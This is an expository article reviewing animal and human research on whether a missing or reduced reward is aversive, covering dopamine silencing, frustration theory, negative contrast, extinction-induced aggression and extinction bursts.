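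Tan and colleagues did this in two ways. They first made the inhibitory cells sensitive to blue light, which raised those cells' firing by 560 per cent and lowered the dopamine cells' firing by 88 per cent. The mice could move freely between chambers, and the laser came on whenever they entered one particular chamber. Before training they spent 50 per cent of their time in that chamber. In the first training session this dropped to 24 per cent, while control mice spent 61 per cent there.

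These mice often turned round at the entrance to the lit chamber. They still avoided it on a later day, with the laser off. They moved through it faster than control mice did, at 0.08 metres per second against 0.05, and then froze in the other chamber for an average of 170 seconds, compared with 35 for the controls.

However, exciting the inhibitory cells may do more than silence the dopamine cells. *Transcriptional profiling aligned with in situ expression image analysis* (2019) discusses the suggestion that some of these inhibitory cells signal how much reward the animal expects. If so, the light may have given the mice a false expectation of reward and then no reward, which would be rather close to real disappointment.

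In their second experiment, Tan and colleagues silenced the dopamine cells directly. The mice spent 50 per cent of their time in the lit chamber before training but only 29 per cent on the second training day, compared with 46 per cent for controls. Again, the mice still avoided the chamber when the laser was off.

Several groups have since found similar results. In *Two eARCHT3.0 Lines for Optogenetic Silencing of Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Neurons*, Krol, Lopez-Huerta and colleagues (2019) bred mice whose dopamine cells respond to light from birth. They used light to silence these cells on one side of the brain during two half-hour sessions, with five or six mice per group. The mice avoided the chamber where the light was on in both sessions, and they still avoided it the next day, when the light was off.

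Danjo, Yoshimi and colleagues (2014) silenced dopamine cells in mice while the mice were in a dark room (*Aversive behavior induced by optogenetic inactivation of ventral tegmental area dopamine neurons*). Mice normally like dark rooms, but these mice immediately began to avoid it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adding a dopamine dip to a good outcome, and the dip outweighed the room's appeal.

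Danjo and colleagues also looked at what happens after the dopamine cells go quiet. Dopamine acts on several kinds of receptor, including D1 and D2. Mice with fewer D2 receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, no longer avoided the place, but reducing D1 receptors there made no difference. *Nucleus accumbens DRD2 receptor agonism attenuates escape behavior* (Côté, Grafelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that activating D2 receptors in the same region weakened the animals' escape behaviour, as one would expect if low dopamine at these receptors helps to drive escape.

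Dopamine cells reach different parts of the nucleus accumbens, and some parts also get extra dopamine during unpleasant events. Silencing the dopamine input might therefore be unpleasant in one part and pleasant in another. Salinas-Hernández, Zafiri and colleagues (2026) tested four parts in mice, most of them male, in *Functional Characterization of Dopamine Projections across Nucleus Accumbens Subregions*. For each part, six or seven mice had light-sensitive dopamine terminals (the endings that release dopamine), and five or six control mice did not. A laser came on whenever a mouse entered one side of a box and stayed on until it left.

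The light-sensitive mice avoided the lit side in all four groups. In three of the groups the light also made them run faster, which could have carried them out of the lit side by accident. But the fourth group avoided it just as clearly without speeding up. Salinas-Hernández and colleagues conclude that silencing is equally aversive in all four parts. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison (p = 0.08) included so few mice that it could easily have missed a real difference.

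They also tested for anxiety, which tends to make mice avoid the middle of an open space and the exposed arms of a raised maze. Three minutes of silencing changed neither behaviour. Silencing may therefore make a place unattractive without making the mouse generally anxious. However, Krol and colleagues warn that silencing terminals for two to five minutes with a closely related protein can increase their spontaneous activity, so the dopamine terminals may not have stayed quiet for the whole test.

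### Forced silence and natural pauses

Tan and colleagues found that a foot shock quietened dopamine cells for about 194 milliseconds on average. Krol and colleagues kept the light on for up to 30 seconds at a time, about 150 times longer. Typical dopamine cells in Tan's anaesthetised mice fired about five times a second before the shock. At that rate, a cell misses about one spike in a natural pause and about 150 in 30 seconds of silence.

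The forced error also does not shrink as the animal learns, whereas a natural error shrinks as the estimate approaches the truth. Suppose a mouse values an empty chamber at 0, its learning rate is 0.1, and each forced silence acts as an error of −4. Its estimate falls to −0.4, then −0.8, and reaches −4 after ten silences. The estimate keeps falling if the experimenter continues, so the mouse can learn that an empty chamber is as bad as one with electric shocks.

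Another problem, which Krol and colleagues note, is that cells silenced by light can fire extra spikes when the light goes off unless the experimenter dims it gradually. A mouse might therefore get a burst of dopamine as it leaves the lit side. It would then spend less time on that side even if the silencing had not bothered it.

Chang and colleagues (2016) came closer to a natural pause by briefly silencing dopamine cells in rats at the moment a reward arrived. The rats later responded less to the cue for that reward, much as they would have if the reward had been smaller than expected. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, explains that recordings show only that dopamine changes along with prediction errors, whereas a brief, well-timed change in dopamine activity can show that it causes learning.

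This is good evidence that a short pause can teach an animal to expect less. It doesn't show that a short pause is aversive, because a rat would also respond less if it had only lowered its estimate of the reward from 10 to 8. A better test would let an animal choose between nothing and a reward paired with a pause of natural length. If the animal preferred nothing, the pause would have made a good outcome worse than no outcome. None of the experiments above did this, although Danjo and colleagues' dark-room experiment is a version of it that used a forced silence instead of a natural pause.

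### Bad feeling or learned devaluation

A simple learning program would also avoid the lit chamber once negative errors had lowered its estimate of the chamber's value. So the mice may avoid the chamber because they have learned to expect less from it, without having felt anything unpleasant there. Schultz interprets the silencing experiments similarly, treating the forced silences as negative prediction errors that teach the animal what to avoid.

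The finding hardest to reconcile with this reading comes from *VTA monosynaptic connections by local glutamate and GABA neurons* (2025). The researchers used light to excite one group of inhibitory cells in the ventral tegmental area. Mice learned a response that switched the light off, but afterwards they did not avoid the place where they had received it. If the light had only taught them to expect less from that place, we would expect them to avoid it. They worked to end a state while they were in it, which fits the definition of an aversive state.

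The researchers suspect that Tan and colleagues saw lasting avoidance because Tan's group used different light settings and a different strain of mouse. The researchers think the effect probably comes from silencing dopamine cells, but they can't rule out an indirect route. The mice learned to switch the light off, but that doesn't settle whether they felt anything either, since a program could learn the same response from the change in its estimates when the light stops.

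Less dopamine may also reduce effort more than enjoyment. In *Locomotor- and Reward-Enhancing Effects of Cocaine Are Differentially Regulated by Chemogenetic Stimulation* (2018), mice whose dopamine cells were made less active through an engineered receptor still preferred a sugary reward to water, but they were less willing to work for it. Their dopamine activity stayed low for much longer than it does in the dip after a missed reward, so the result shows only that low dopamine need not spoil a reward that the animal already has.

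### The same puff of air in a rich and a poor setting

Matsumoto and colleagues found that the same unpleasant event can affect dopamine cells differently in different settings, so a dip in their firing isn't simply the brain's response to unpleasantness. They recorded from 72 dopamine cells in 14 mice, using light to confirm the cells' identity. One smell meant that water might come, and another meant a 90 per cent chance of a mildly unpleasant puff of air. The first smell led to water 20 per cent of the time in the poor setting and 90 per cent of the time in the rich setting.

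In settings with little reward, most dopamine cells fired less after an air puff. When a single smell predicted both water and a puff, their response reflected the combined value of the two. In settings with plenty of reward, the cells first fired a quick burst, which masked the drop in firing.

This burst may not mean that the puff was less unpleasant. Another possible explanation, from Schultz's review, is that dopamine cells respond at first to almost anything that might turn out to be a reward, and more readily where rewards are common. Either way, the dopamine response alone can't show how unpleasant an event was. The comparison used air puffs, so it doesn't show that a setting with frequent rewards also hides the dip after a missing reward.

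### Does dopamine signal prediction error at all?

Researchers agree that dopamine cells pause when an expected reward does not come, and they have seen the wider pattern of prediction errors in monkeys, rats and mice. They disagree about what the dopamine signal is for. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, prompting the animal to look back for what led to them. On that theory, dopamine doesn't signal a prediction error in the sense used here.

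*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports a fairly direct test of the prediction-error theory. Researchers gave five mice a smell and then, on 75 per cent of trials, activated their dopamine cells with light, matching the strength of the light to the effect of a drop of water. Over training, the dopamine response moved to the smell, the response to the light shrank, and dopamine dipped when the light did not come. An earlier report had not found this pattern. The mice lost no food or water on the trials without light, so a dip can occur when only the dopamine itself is missing. The study was small, with three control mice, but its results match the temporal-difference theory's predictions.

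Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (2024), researchers recorded large rises in dopamine after rewards and large falls when rewards were omitted. But when they stimulated dopamine cells at the time of the outcome, the animals' next choice didn't change. The data favoured no effect over a reward-like effect by about 21 to 1. The stimulation did make the animals start the next trial sooner.

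In that task, the animals seem to have used the reward as evidence about which option was currently good, without needing dopamine to update their choice. The researchers added dopamine rather than removing it, so the result is only indirect evidence about dips. But if it also holds for dips, an animal could learn from a missing reward without the dip, which would have a different function, such as making the animal slower to try again.

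The argument that disappointment is unavoidable depends partly on what dopamine cells compute. Even if some shortfalls are inevitable, they necessarily lead to dopamine dips only if these cells compute something like the prediction error. The evidence that they do is strong but incomplete.

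## Do animals treat a smaller reward as a bad one?

Rats and monkeys that expect a good reward often turn down a lesser one that they would normally accept. In rats, the refusal usually wears off within a few sessions. While it lasts, they show signs of an aversive state: they learn to escape the place where the reward shrank, their stress hormones rise, and they choose to drink more alcohol or sedative. Each sign could be explained without an aversive state, but the explanation would differ for each, whereas a single aversive state would account for all of them, at least when the drop in reward is large.

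### Lettuce instead of banana

The first experiments came in 1928 from the laboratory of Edward Tolman, a psychologist who held that animals learn what to expect as well as what to do. O. L. Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly swapped it for lettuce. Monkeys normally eat lettuce, but these refused it. Green and colleagues note that the monkeys also behaved aggressively towards the experimenter.

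It is hard to tell from this whether the monkeys had come to find the lettuce unpleasant. They also searched for the banana, and an animal that believes a banana is nearby has good reason to ignore lettuce.

Dachowski and Brazier, in *Consummatory incentive contrast*, describe an experiment in which M. H. Elliott's rats learned to run a maze. One group ran for bran mash, which rats like very much, and the other for sunflower seeds. According to Ormrod (2008), the bran group ran faster until Elliott switched it to sunflower seeds on the tenth day. It then ran more slowly and made more errors than the group that had received seeds from the start.

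Rats switched to a smaller reward ran less eagerly for it than rats that had never received a larger one. This is surprising because the smaller reward alone explains only why the switched rats ran less eagerly than before.

Elliott changed the kind of food, though, so the seeds were also new to the switched rats. Leo Crespi got a similar result in 1942 by changing only the amount of food at the end of a straight runway. *How it all began*, a history of the field from Texas Christian University, records that he called it the depression effect. Researchers now call it successive negative contrast. Animals switched to a smaller reward respond less to it than animals that never had a larger one.

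Larger cuts in reward have larger effects. In *Negative contrast effect as a function of magnitude of reward decrement* (1966), DiLollo and Beez trained rats to run for 4, 8 or 16 small food pellets, then gave all of them one pellet per trial for 14 more trials. The rats whose reward fell the most showed the most contrast.

The basic learning rule can't produce this. When the reward drops from 10 to 6, the agent's estimate approaches 6 from above, so it should never value the 6 less than an agent that has only ever had 6 does. This gradual fall without overshooting is called reversed contrast. A rat whose responding drops below the control level must be doing something besides correcting its estimate.

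### Drinking less and running slower

Most modern experiments use sugar water. Hungry rats drink a 32 per cent sucrose solution in ten sessions of about five minutes. In the eleventh session they get a 4 per cent solution instead, while a control group has had 4 per cent all along. Green and colleagues report that the downshifted rats drink far less than the controls at first, then recover to the control level over later sessions. The sessions are usually a day apart, so the rats probably don't drink less merely because their tongues are still adapted to the stronger solution.

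Contrast in running is less dependable, although *The effect of chlorpromazine on the depression effect* calls it "one of the most reliable phenomena in rat psychology" and reports that chlorpromazine, a tranquilliser, didn't remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Sastre and colleagues, rats that ran down a runway for sucrose slowed gradually after a switch to a weaker solution, and only to the usual speed for that solution. DiLollo and Beez used pellets, so the type of reward may matter.

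Sastre's rats did show contrast once they reached the sucrose. They began to lick, stopped after a few seconds to move around the box, and licked less than rats that had always had the weaker solution. Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of memory. A rat that shows contrast while running has to recall the old reward before it reaches the new one, whereas a rat that is already drinking only has to notice that the solution differs from what it used to get.

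In Sastre's study, the same rats, facing the same shortfall, adjusted one behaviour to the level that suited the smaller reward but reduced another below it. So a negative prediction error doesn't push everything an animal does below that level, which matters for the argument that disappointment is unavoidable.

Rats lick less after a downshift even when experimenters restrain them, so searching for the stronger solution can't be the only reason the unrestrained rats stopped licking.

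Rats can also drink less of a good solution because they expect a better one, even when they have lost nothing. If a bottle of 4 per cent sucrose always comes just before a bottle of 32 per cent, rats lick less from the first bottle than they do when both contain 4 per cent. Kawasaki and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the central part of the amygdala, a brain region with a large role in fear. This reduced the drop in drinking after a downshift, but the rats still drank less when they expected a better solution. Holding back for a better drink and reacting to a lost one therefore seem to depend on different brain processes.

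### Amsel's frustration theory

Abram Amsel, an American psychologist, presented the best-known explanation of contrast at a conference in 1951. The leading theoretical journal in psychology promptly rejected an extended version. *Precis of Frustration Theory* (Amsel, 1994) summarises the theory as it stood four decades later.

In Amsel's account, a rat repeatedly runs down a runway and finds food. After enough trials, seeing the runway makes the rat anticipate the reward, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. If the reward is then missing, late or smaller than anticipated, the rat enters a state that Amsel calls primary frustration. This reaction is unlearned, temporary and aversive. It depends on the anticipation, so an empty box doesn't frustrate a rat that has never found food there.

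Primary frustration energises whatever the animal does next and produces an internal sensation that can act as a cue, as hunger can.

After the rat has been frustrated several times at the end of the runway, the runway itself begins to arouse anticipatory frustration, first near the goal and later further back. This is a learned reaction, like fear of a light that comes before a shock. The anticipated food draws the rat forwards and the anticipated frustration pushes it away, and this conflict makes it slow down and behave more erratically.

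On this theory, frustration speeds an animal up just after a disappointing outcome and slows it down on the way to the next one.

A made-up example shows how the conflict could produce contrast and then recovery. Suppose a rat's reward drops from 10 to 6. Its urge to approach follows the ordinary learning rule with a learning rate of 0.1. Its urge to avoid starts at 0 and on each trial moves halfway towards the size of the latest shortfall.

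| Trials after the drop | Urge to approach | Urge to avoid | Approach minus avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

A rat that had always received 6 would stay at 6, but the downshifted rat falls below 6 on the third trial and reaches its lowest point around the sixth. It then slowly climbs back, because the shortfalls shrink as it learns to expect less. In 1982, Helen Daly and J. T. Daly published a much fuller model that combines Amsel's theory with a standard prediction-error rule and covers more than 30 learning situations.

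A programmer could write these two urges into a few lines of code. The example shows that contrast needs a second process alongside the ordinary correction, but that process needn't be unpleasant.

Some findings fit the idea of a conflict. Green and colleagues report that contrast in drinking can disappear when the rats are not hungry, as it should if the conflict depends on wanting the sucrose. But rats that aren't hungry drink little anyway, which leaves less room for a difference between the groups. Drugs that reduce anxiety tend to weaken contrast only once the rat has something to dread, after some experience of the weaker solution.

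### Contrast without frustration

E. J. Capaldi proposed that contrast comes from memory. On his account, a rat learns to run partly in response to its memory of the last reward. If the rewards have all been large, the memory of a large reward becomes a cue for running. After a downshift, the rat remembers a small reward, and that memory has never been a cue for running, so the rat slows down.

Calef, Hopkins and colleagues (1973) tested this in *Performance to varied reward following continuous reward training in the runway*. Their rats first got a large reward on every trial, then a mixture of large and small ones. During the mixture they ran more slowly after both large and small rewards. If Capaldi were right, a rat should run as before after a large reward, because it has its usual cue. Amsel's theory predicts the slowing, because the runway now arouses anticipatory frustration whatever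 happened on the last trial.

Rats also show contrast when they choose. In an experiment by Conrad and Papini (2018), one lever came with 12 food pellets and another with 2, and rats given a choice pressed the 12-pellet lever more. When the researchers cut its reward to 2 pellets, the same as the other lever's, the rats preferred the lever that had always come with 2. A simple learner would lower its estimate for the first lever from 12 towards 2, so it would never have a reason to switch.

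Green and colleagues say that the cause of this switch is still unclear. The downshifted lever may have become unattractive, or the steady lever may have become more attractive by comparison. The two kinds of contrast also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. When researchers disrupted the dorsal hippocampus, an area important for memory, rats kept choosing the lever that used to bring 12 pellets, but they still showed normal contrast in drinking.

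A rat might also treat a cut in its reward as a sign that the supply is running out, and so expect even less next time. Its estimate would then fall below the current reward and recover once the supply proved steady, without any frustration. None of these experiments rules this out, because a drop in responding is not enough to show that the rat's state is aversive.

### The double runway

Amsel needed a way to measure primary frustration directly. In *The Origin of the “Frustration Effect”*, he recalls that he and Jacqueline Roussel, an undergraduate, built two straight runways out of pine boards and wire mesh and joined them end to end. The goal box at the end of the first runway was also the starting point for the second, which led to another goal box. Their only other equipment was a stopwatch.

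Amsel and Roussel trained hungry rats to expect food in both goal boxes of a double runway. They then left the first box empty on a random half of the trials. The rats ran down the second runway faster after finding the first box empty than after finding food there. This became known as the frustration effect, and the double runway became a standard piece of equipment.

But perhaps eating made the rats less eager for more food, so they ran more slowly after a meal rather than faster after an empty box. That would explain the difference in speed without frustration.

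Green and colleagues consider the most plausible rival explanation to be that eating the reward slowed the rats down. One of the two replies they describe comes from experiments that compared two groups of trials, neither with food in the first stage. In one group, a signal that usually meant food made the omission unexpected. The rats still responded more vigorously in that group, although no meal could have slowed them down in the other.

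The other experiment replaced the runways with a box in which each trial had two parts. Food came unpredictably in the first part and every time in the second. With a gap of 2 seconds between the parts, rats responded faster after a missing reward than after a reward. With longer gaps, of up to 20 seconds, the difference vanished because the rats responded more slowly after missing rewards and faster after rewards. So some of the original effect probably came from eating, and some came from a burst of energy that wears off within seconds.

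Even the part of the frustration effect that comes from the missing reward shows only that omission energises animals. Excitement also energises them, so the effect is weak evidence for an aversive state.

### Why rats persist when rewards are unreliable

Rats that have found food at the end of a runway every time soon stop running once the food stops coming, while rats that have found it only half the time keep running for longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

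Suppose two simple learners have a learning rate of 0.1 and the reward is 10. After training, the one that always gets the reward expects 10, and the one that gets it half the time expects about 5. After ten trials without a reward, these estimates fall to about 3.5 and 1.7. The learner that always got the reward still expects twice as much, so it should keep running for longer. Muzio and colleagues report that toads behave this way but rats don't.

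Amsel explains the effect in four stages:

1. The rat finds food on some trials and comes to anticipate it.
2. The empty trials now cause primary frustration, and the runway begins to arouse anticipatory frustration.
3. The rat has a conflict and runs more erratically.
4. The rat sometimes runs while anticipating frustration and finds food after all. Anticipatory frustration gradually becomes a cue to keep going.

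He calls the last stage counterconditioning and bases it on Pavlov's finding that a dog will salivate at an electric shock that reliably comes before food. When the food stops, a rat that has reached this stage responds to its frustration by running. A rat that always found food has no such training, so its frustration drives it away.

Amsel's theory also allows a rat to stay stuck in the conflict, or to learn to avoid the goal and give up sooner than usual. Because the theory can explain both persistence and giving up, it is hard to refute with any single result.

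There are also simpler explanations. A rat that has always found food can tell from the first empty trial that something has changed. For a rat that finds food half the time, any five trials in a row will all be empty by chance one time in 32, so it needs longer to notice. Another possible explanation is Capaldi's memory theory, in which a rat on an unreliable schedule often finds food on the trial after an empty one, so the memory of an empty trial becomes a cue for running.

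The effect carries over to situations where a failure to notice the change can't explain it. In one set of experiments that Amsel describes, rats always found food in a black runway but only sometimes in a white one. When the food stopped in both, they kept running in both, although the change in the black runway should have been obvious. In another, by Ross (1964), rats first got unreliable rewards while hungry, then learned a different response while thirsty, with a reward every time. They still persisted when the rewards stopped.

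Capaldi's theory explains these results better, because a memory of getting nothing could carry over from one runway to another. But it doesn't obviously explain Amsel's experiments with shocks. Rats that had learned to approach a place where they got a shock later took longer to stop responding for food, and so did rats that had simply received shocks in another setting. This suggests that the rats carried over a way of coping with something disruptive. Amsel doesn't equate frustration with fear, but he holds that both can disrupt behaviour and that animals can learn to persist through both.

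Since the 1960s, breeders have selected two lines of rats, one that learns quickly to avoid a shock and one that learns slowly. Green and colleagues report that the slow learners show more contrast in both running and drinking, and a larger partial reinforcement effect. A shared emotional reaction could explain why these differences occur together.

Amsel reports that the partial reinforcement effect appears in rat pups at 12 to 14 days old, but successive negative contrast appears only at 25 or 26 days. By 16 to 18 days, pups already persist longer after training with rewards that vary in size, so they can presumably tell large rewards from small ones. If frustration causes both effects, something else must delay contrast for another week.

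Dopamine may contribute to persistence through a process unrelated to feeling bad. Green and colleagues describe some dopamine cells in rats that fire more when an expected reward doesn't come, about 0.2 seconds after other dopamine cells pause. When researchers used light to stimulate dopamine inputs to the nucleus accumbens during missing rewards, the rats kept trying for longer. A missing reward can therefore trigger a signal that helps the animal keep going, as well as one that lowers its estimate of the reward.

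### Do rats try to get away?

Daly's experiments, which she reviewed in 1974, are probably the most direct test of whether animals find a reduced reward aversive. Rats learned to expect food in a box and then found less of it, or none. They could leave by jumping a hurdle into another box that had no food. The rats learned to jump, and did so faster than rats that had not previously received a larger reward. Norris and colleagues reported the same kind of escape in 2009.

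This comes close to meeting the definition of an aversive state. The rats might have jumped at first to look for the missing food. But they never found any on the other side, so if that were their only reason, they should have jumped less with practice. A better objection is that frustration energises behaviour in general, which may explain some of the extra speed.

However, rats don't flee from every reduced reward. In the sucrose experiments, they drink less of the 4 per cent solution after a downshift but usually still drink some. If it had become worse than nothing, they would have no reason to return to it within the same session. Amsel's idea of a conflict fits this behaviour better than the idea that the weaker solution has simply become bad.

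### Stress hormones

Three studies between 1985 and 2009 measured hormones in the blood of rats switched from 32 to 4 per cent sucrose. These rats had more corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats, and more of the hormone that triggers its release than rats that had always received 4 per cent.

Loss of interest alone shouldn't raise stress hormones, but corticosterone also rises during exercise and sex, so the increase could reflect arousal of any kind. Combining a downshift with a clear stressor gives stronger evidence. When researchers restrained rats before the session, rats that had just been switched from a stronger sucrose solution to a weaker one drank even less, while rats that had always had the weaker one drank as usual. Green and colleagues report that pain from an injection in the foot similarly strengthened the reaction to a downshift. Stress therefore adds to the effect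 of losing a reward without putting rats off sucrose in general.

Corticosterone also seems to strengthen the memory of a loss. Rats injected with it right after their first session with the weaker solution took longer to return to normal drinking. This happened after a drop from 32 to 4 per cent, but not after a drop from 8 to 4.

Green and colleagues argue that frustration arises only when the gap between the expected and the actual reward is large enough. The hormone result fits this view, which counts against the claim that every shortfall is aversive. Most prediction errors are small in a learner with any experience, so an animal could make hundreds of small corrections without frustration. It would still have large errors if its rewards varied a lot or its world suddenly got worse.

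### Choosing alcohol or a sedative

If losing a reward is unpleasant, rats might take a drug that makes them feel better. Manzo and colleagues tested this in 2015. Rats drank 32 per cent sucrose in ten sessions, and after each session they had two hours to choose between bottles. One of the bottles contained 2 per cent alcohol for some rats and chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety, for others. A control group had only water.

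After the sucrose dropped to 4 per cent, the rats drank more alcohol and more chlordiazepoxide. Rats that had always had 4 per cent did not. Rats whose sucrose dropped but who had only water didn't drink more of it, which rules out thirst. The rats also had no obvious reason to want chlordiazepoxide for its taste or calories. Later experiments found the same increase with alcohol at strengths from 2 to 32 per cent.

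The alcohol also seems to have reduced the rats' anxiety. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats that had drunk more alcohol after a downshift in reward later poked their heads into more holes in a board, which researchers take as a sign of lower anxiety. Rats that had experience with unreliable rewards, or access to a running wheel, didn't increase their drinking. In Amsel's terms, the rats with unreliable rewards had already learned to cope with frustration.

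Some evidence conflicts with the idea that rats drink to relieve frustration. If they did, one would expect the rats slowest to recover from a downshift to want alcohol most. In a different kind of test, rats have to press a lever more and more times for each drink, and researchers record how far they go before giving up. The rats that recovered fastest worked hardest for alcohol. Green and colleagues mention another possibility, that a downshift makes rats seek stimulation, including from alcohol. That could explain why they drink alcohol, but it is a poor explanation for the sedative.

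## Do outbursts when rewards stop show that omission is unpleasant?

Pigeons often attack a nearby pigeon when their food stops, and rats may press a lever faster for a minute or so after it stops delivering food. The attacks are moderate evidence that losing all of an expected reward is aversive. The faster pressing is much weaker evidence, because most of the increase, and perhaps all of it, could occur because the rats no longer spend time eating.

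### Pigeons that attack when the food stops

The psychologist Nathan Azrin had already studied how pain makes animals fight. In *Extinction-induced aggression*, Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966) tested whether the end of food has the same effect. Periods when pigeons could peck a key for food alternated with periods when pecking brought nothing. When the food stopped, the pigeons attacked another pigeon placed nearby.

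*Avian Emotions*, a review, quotes the researchers' description of the attacks. The attacker often paced in front of the key before pecking hard at the other bird's throat and head, especially around the eyes, pulling out feathers and bruising the skin. Some pigeons also attacked a stuffed pigeon, which can't have provoked them.

Hunger alone doesn't explain the attacks. A pigeon gets hungrier the longer it goes without food, but the attacks got shorter over that time. They were longer if the bird had received more food beforehand, and so had more reason to expect it. Birds that had eaten their fill attacked less, as you'd expect if they cared less about losing the food.

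Pigeons that had been kept apart from other pigeons also attacked, so the attacks didn't depend on having learned from past competition that fighting wins food. Azrin and colleagues also did not find that the birds had learned to attack because food happened to return afterwards. The pigeons attacked even when they had received the food without pecking for it, so they weren't just reacting to a key that no longer worked.

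Two other results are harder to interpret. The birds attacked even when a signal announced that the food was about to stop. A signal only moves the negative prediction error earlier, so this doesn't rule out a reaction to the shortfall. But periods with and without food alternated repeatedly, so a bird that had learned the pattern should have been less surprised each time.

The pigeons also attacked only if they had eaten the food; seeing and hearing it arrive was not enough. Perhaps birds that never got to eat lost nothing when the food stopped. Or perhaps a few mouthfuls leave a hungry pigeon worked up for a while, and it attacks because it has just eaten, not because it expected more. Researchers could test these explanations by giving two groups the same meal and making its end a surprise for only one of them.

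Azrin and colleagues concluded that the change from food to no food was aversive. Part of the case is that pain has a similar effect. Azrin, Hutchinson and McLaughlin (1965, *The opportunity for aggression as an operant reinforcer during aversive stimulation*) gave squirrel monkeys a chain that brought them an object to attack. The monkeys rarely pulled the chain until they received painful shocks, and then they pulled it more. Pain therefore made attacking something the monkeys would work for.

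An attack doesn't prove that a pigeon is in an aversive state, because animals also fight over territory and mates. But a drug experiment supports a link between the two. In *Extinction-induced mirror responding as a baseline for studying drug effects on aggression* (1976), pigeons attacked a mirror at the start of each period without food. Before each of 60 daily sessions, researchers gave them chlordiazepoxide, the sedative that rats chose to drink after a reward downshift. The attacks fell sharply at first and generally stayed low, then returned to their earlier level when the drug stopped. The birds pecked the key about as much as before, so the drug hadn't just made them sluggish, but it may reduce aggression whatever the cause.

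### Other animals and people

Chickens also become aggressive when food stops, and when they can see food but can't reach it. Hooded rats fight when a lever stops delivering food. They press it faster at the same time, and the extra pressing fades before the fighting does.

However, Mustaca, Martínez and Papini reported in 2000 that a surprising loss of reward made rats less aggressive. An unpleasant state could make an animal attack in one setting and withdraw in another, so this may not be a contradiction. But if both more and less aggression can count as signs of frustration, neither is strong evidence on its own.

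The best human experiment is from Kelly and colleagues (1970), in *An extinction-induced increase in an aggressive response with humans*. Nine teenagers earned money in a simple task. They could also choose between pressing a button and punching, and they normally preferred the button. When the money stopped, seven of the nine punched more. The researchers then replaced punching with a non-aggressive response that the participants also disliked. Neither this response nor button pressing increased when the money stopped, so the teenagers weren't just doing more of everything or trying whatever they usually avoided.

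An experiment with younger children gave a less clear result. Eight girls and eight boys at nursery school earned pennies by pressing a bar, and could also hit an inflatable doll. They hit the doll after the pennies stopped, but they also hit it in the baseline periods, and never while every press earned a penny. The children may have been too busy to hit the doll while they were earning pennies, so the end of the reward may have given them time to hit it without provoking them.

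### What counts as a burst

An extinction burst is a temporary rise in a learned behaviour soon after it stops being rewarded, compared with its level just before. Most researchers measure how often the behaviour occurs, and some measure how forceful it is.

Bursts matter to therapists who treat dangerous habits. If a child hits himself because it brings attention, a therapist may have people stop giving him attention for it. The child may then hit himself more before he does it less. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a response to criticism of therapies based on applied behaviour analysis, reports that some autism rights activists believe withholding rewards in this way can cause trauma.

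Most treatments don't produce a measurable burst. Lerman and Iwata, in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment* (1995), found bursts in 24 per cent of 113 sets of treatment data. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for therapists, gives the rate as 36 per cent when therapists only withheld the reward and 12 per cent when they also did something else, such as rewarding a different behaviour. Muething, Cariveau and colleagues (2024), in *Descriptive characteristics of extinction bursts*, found bursts in 24 per cent of another 108 cases.

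Other figures are higher. Lerman, Iwata and Wallace (1999) found bursts, more aggression or both in about half of 41 people treated for self-injury. That figure is not comparable with 24 per cent, because it includes people who became more aggressive without a burst. Vanderbilt University reported an experiment in which 26 of 69 participants (38 per cent) showed a burst when their responses stopped bringing rewards.

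The figure also depends on how researchers define a burst. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* points out that Lerman and Iwata counted a burst only when the behaviour rose above its highest level during the baseline, when it still brought the reward. A person whose behaviour varied a lot between sessions could easily have a real burst that didn't exceed that level.

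The length of the time window matters just as much. Suppose a child hits himself 10 times a minute while it brings attention. When the attention stops, he does so 20 times in the first minute, a burst at twice the usual rate, then 8, 6, 4 and 2 times in the next four minutes, and then not at all. The average over a ten-minute session is only 4 a minute, so a researcher who records one number per session would see an immediate improvement. Pigeon experiments also almost never show a burst when responses are averaged over whole sessions. They sometimes show one in the first minute, though not reliably even in the same bird.

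It's hard to say how common bursts are, but they are not an inevitable reaction to losing a reward. The figure of 24 per cent is too low if many people have a short burst that the usual records miss. *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* notes that side effects occur too unreliably to fit well with therapists' concerns about them.

### Shahan's explanation without frustration

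In Amsel's frustration theory, a missing reward energises whatever the animal does next. He used this to explain why rats in the double runway ran faster after finding no reward. A burst of lever pressing when rewards stop would be the same effect.

Timothy Shahan, a psychologist who studies learning in rats, proposed a different explanation in 2022. Collecting and eating a reward takes time, and an animal can't press a lever while it is eating. When the food stops, that time becomes free, and the animal uses some of it to press the lever.

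If a rat gets a pellet for every press and takes 2 seconds to press and 4 seconds to eat, it presses 10 times a minute. When the pellets stop, it presses 30 times a minute, though each press still takes 2 seconds.

Shahan's full account builds on the matching law, an old finding that animals divide their time between activities roughly in proportion to what each one brings. A simplified version is:

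pressing rate = k × V / (V + E + c)

V is how much pressing has been worth to the animal, weighted toward recent experience. E is the pull of eating and everything else the animal does with the reward, c is the pull of all other activities, and k is the rate at which the animal would press if it did nothing else.

Let k be 60 presses a minute and c be 2. While food is plentiful, V and E are both 10, so the rat presses 60 × 10/22, or about 27 times a minute. When the food stops, E drops to zero at once, but V is still 10 because the rat has only just begun to learn that pressing no longer brings food. The rate jumps to 60 × 10/12, or 50 presses a minute. As V falls, pressing slows, returning to about 27 a minute when V reaches about 1.7.

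When food is scarce, the burst is much smaller. With V and E both at 1, the rate rises only from 15 to 20, and it returns to 15 once V has fallen by a third, which could easily happen before anyone notices a burst. The theory therefore explains why bursts are short, why they often don't occur, and why they mostly follow rich rewards.

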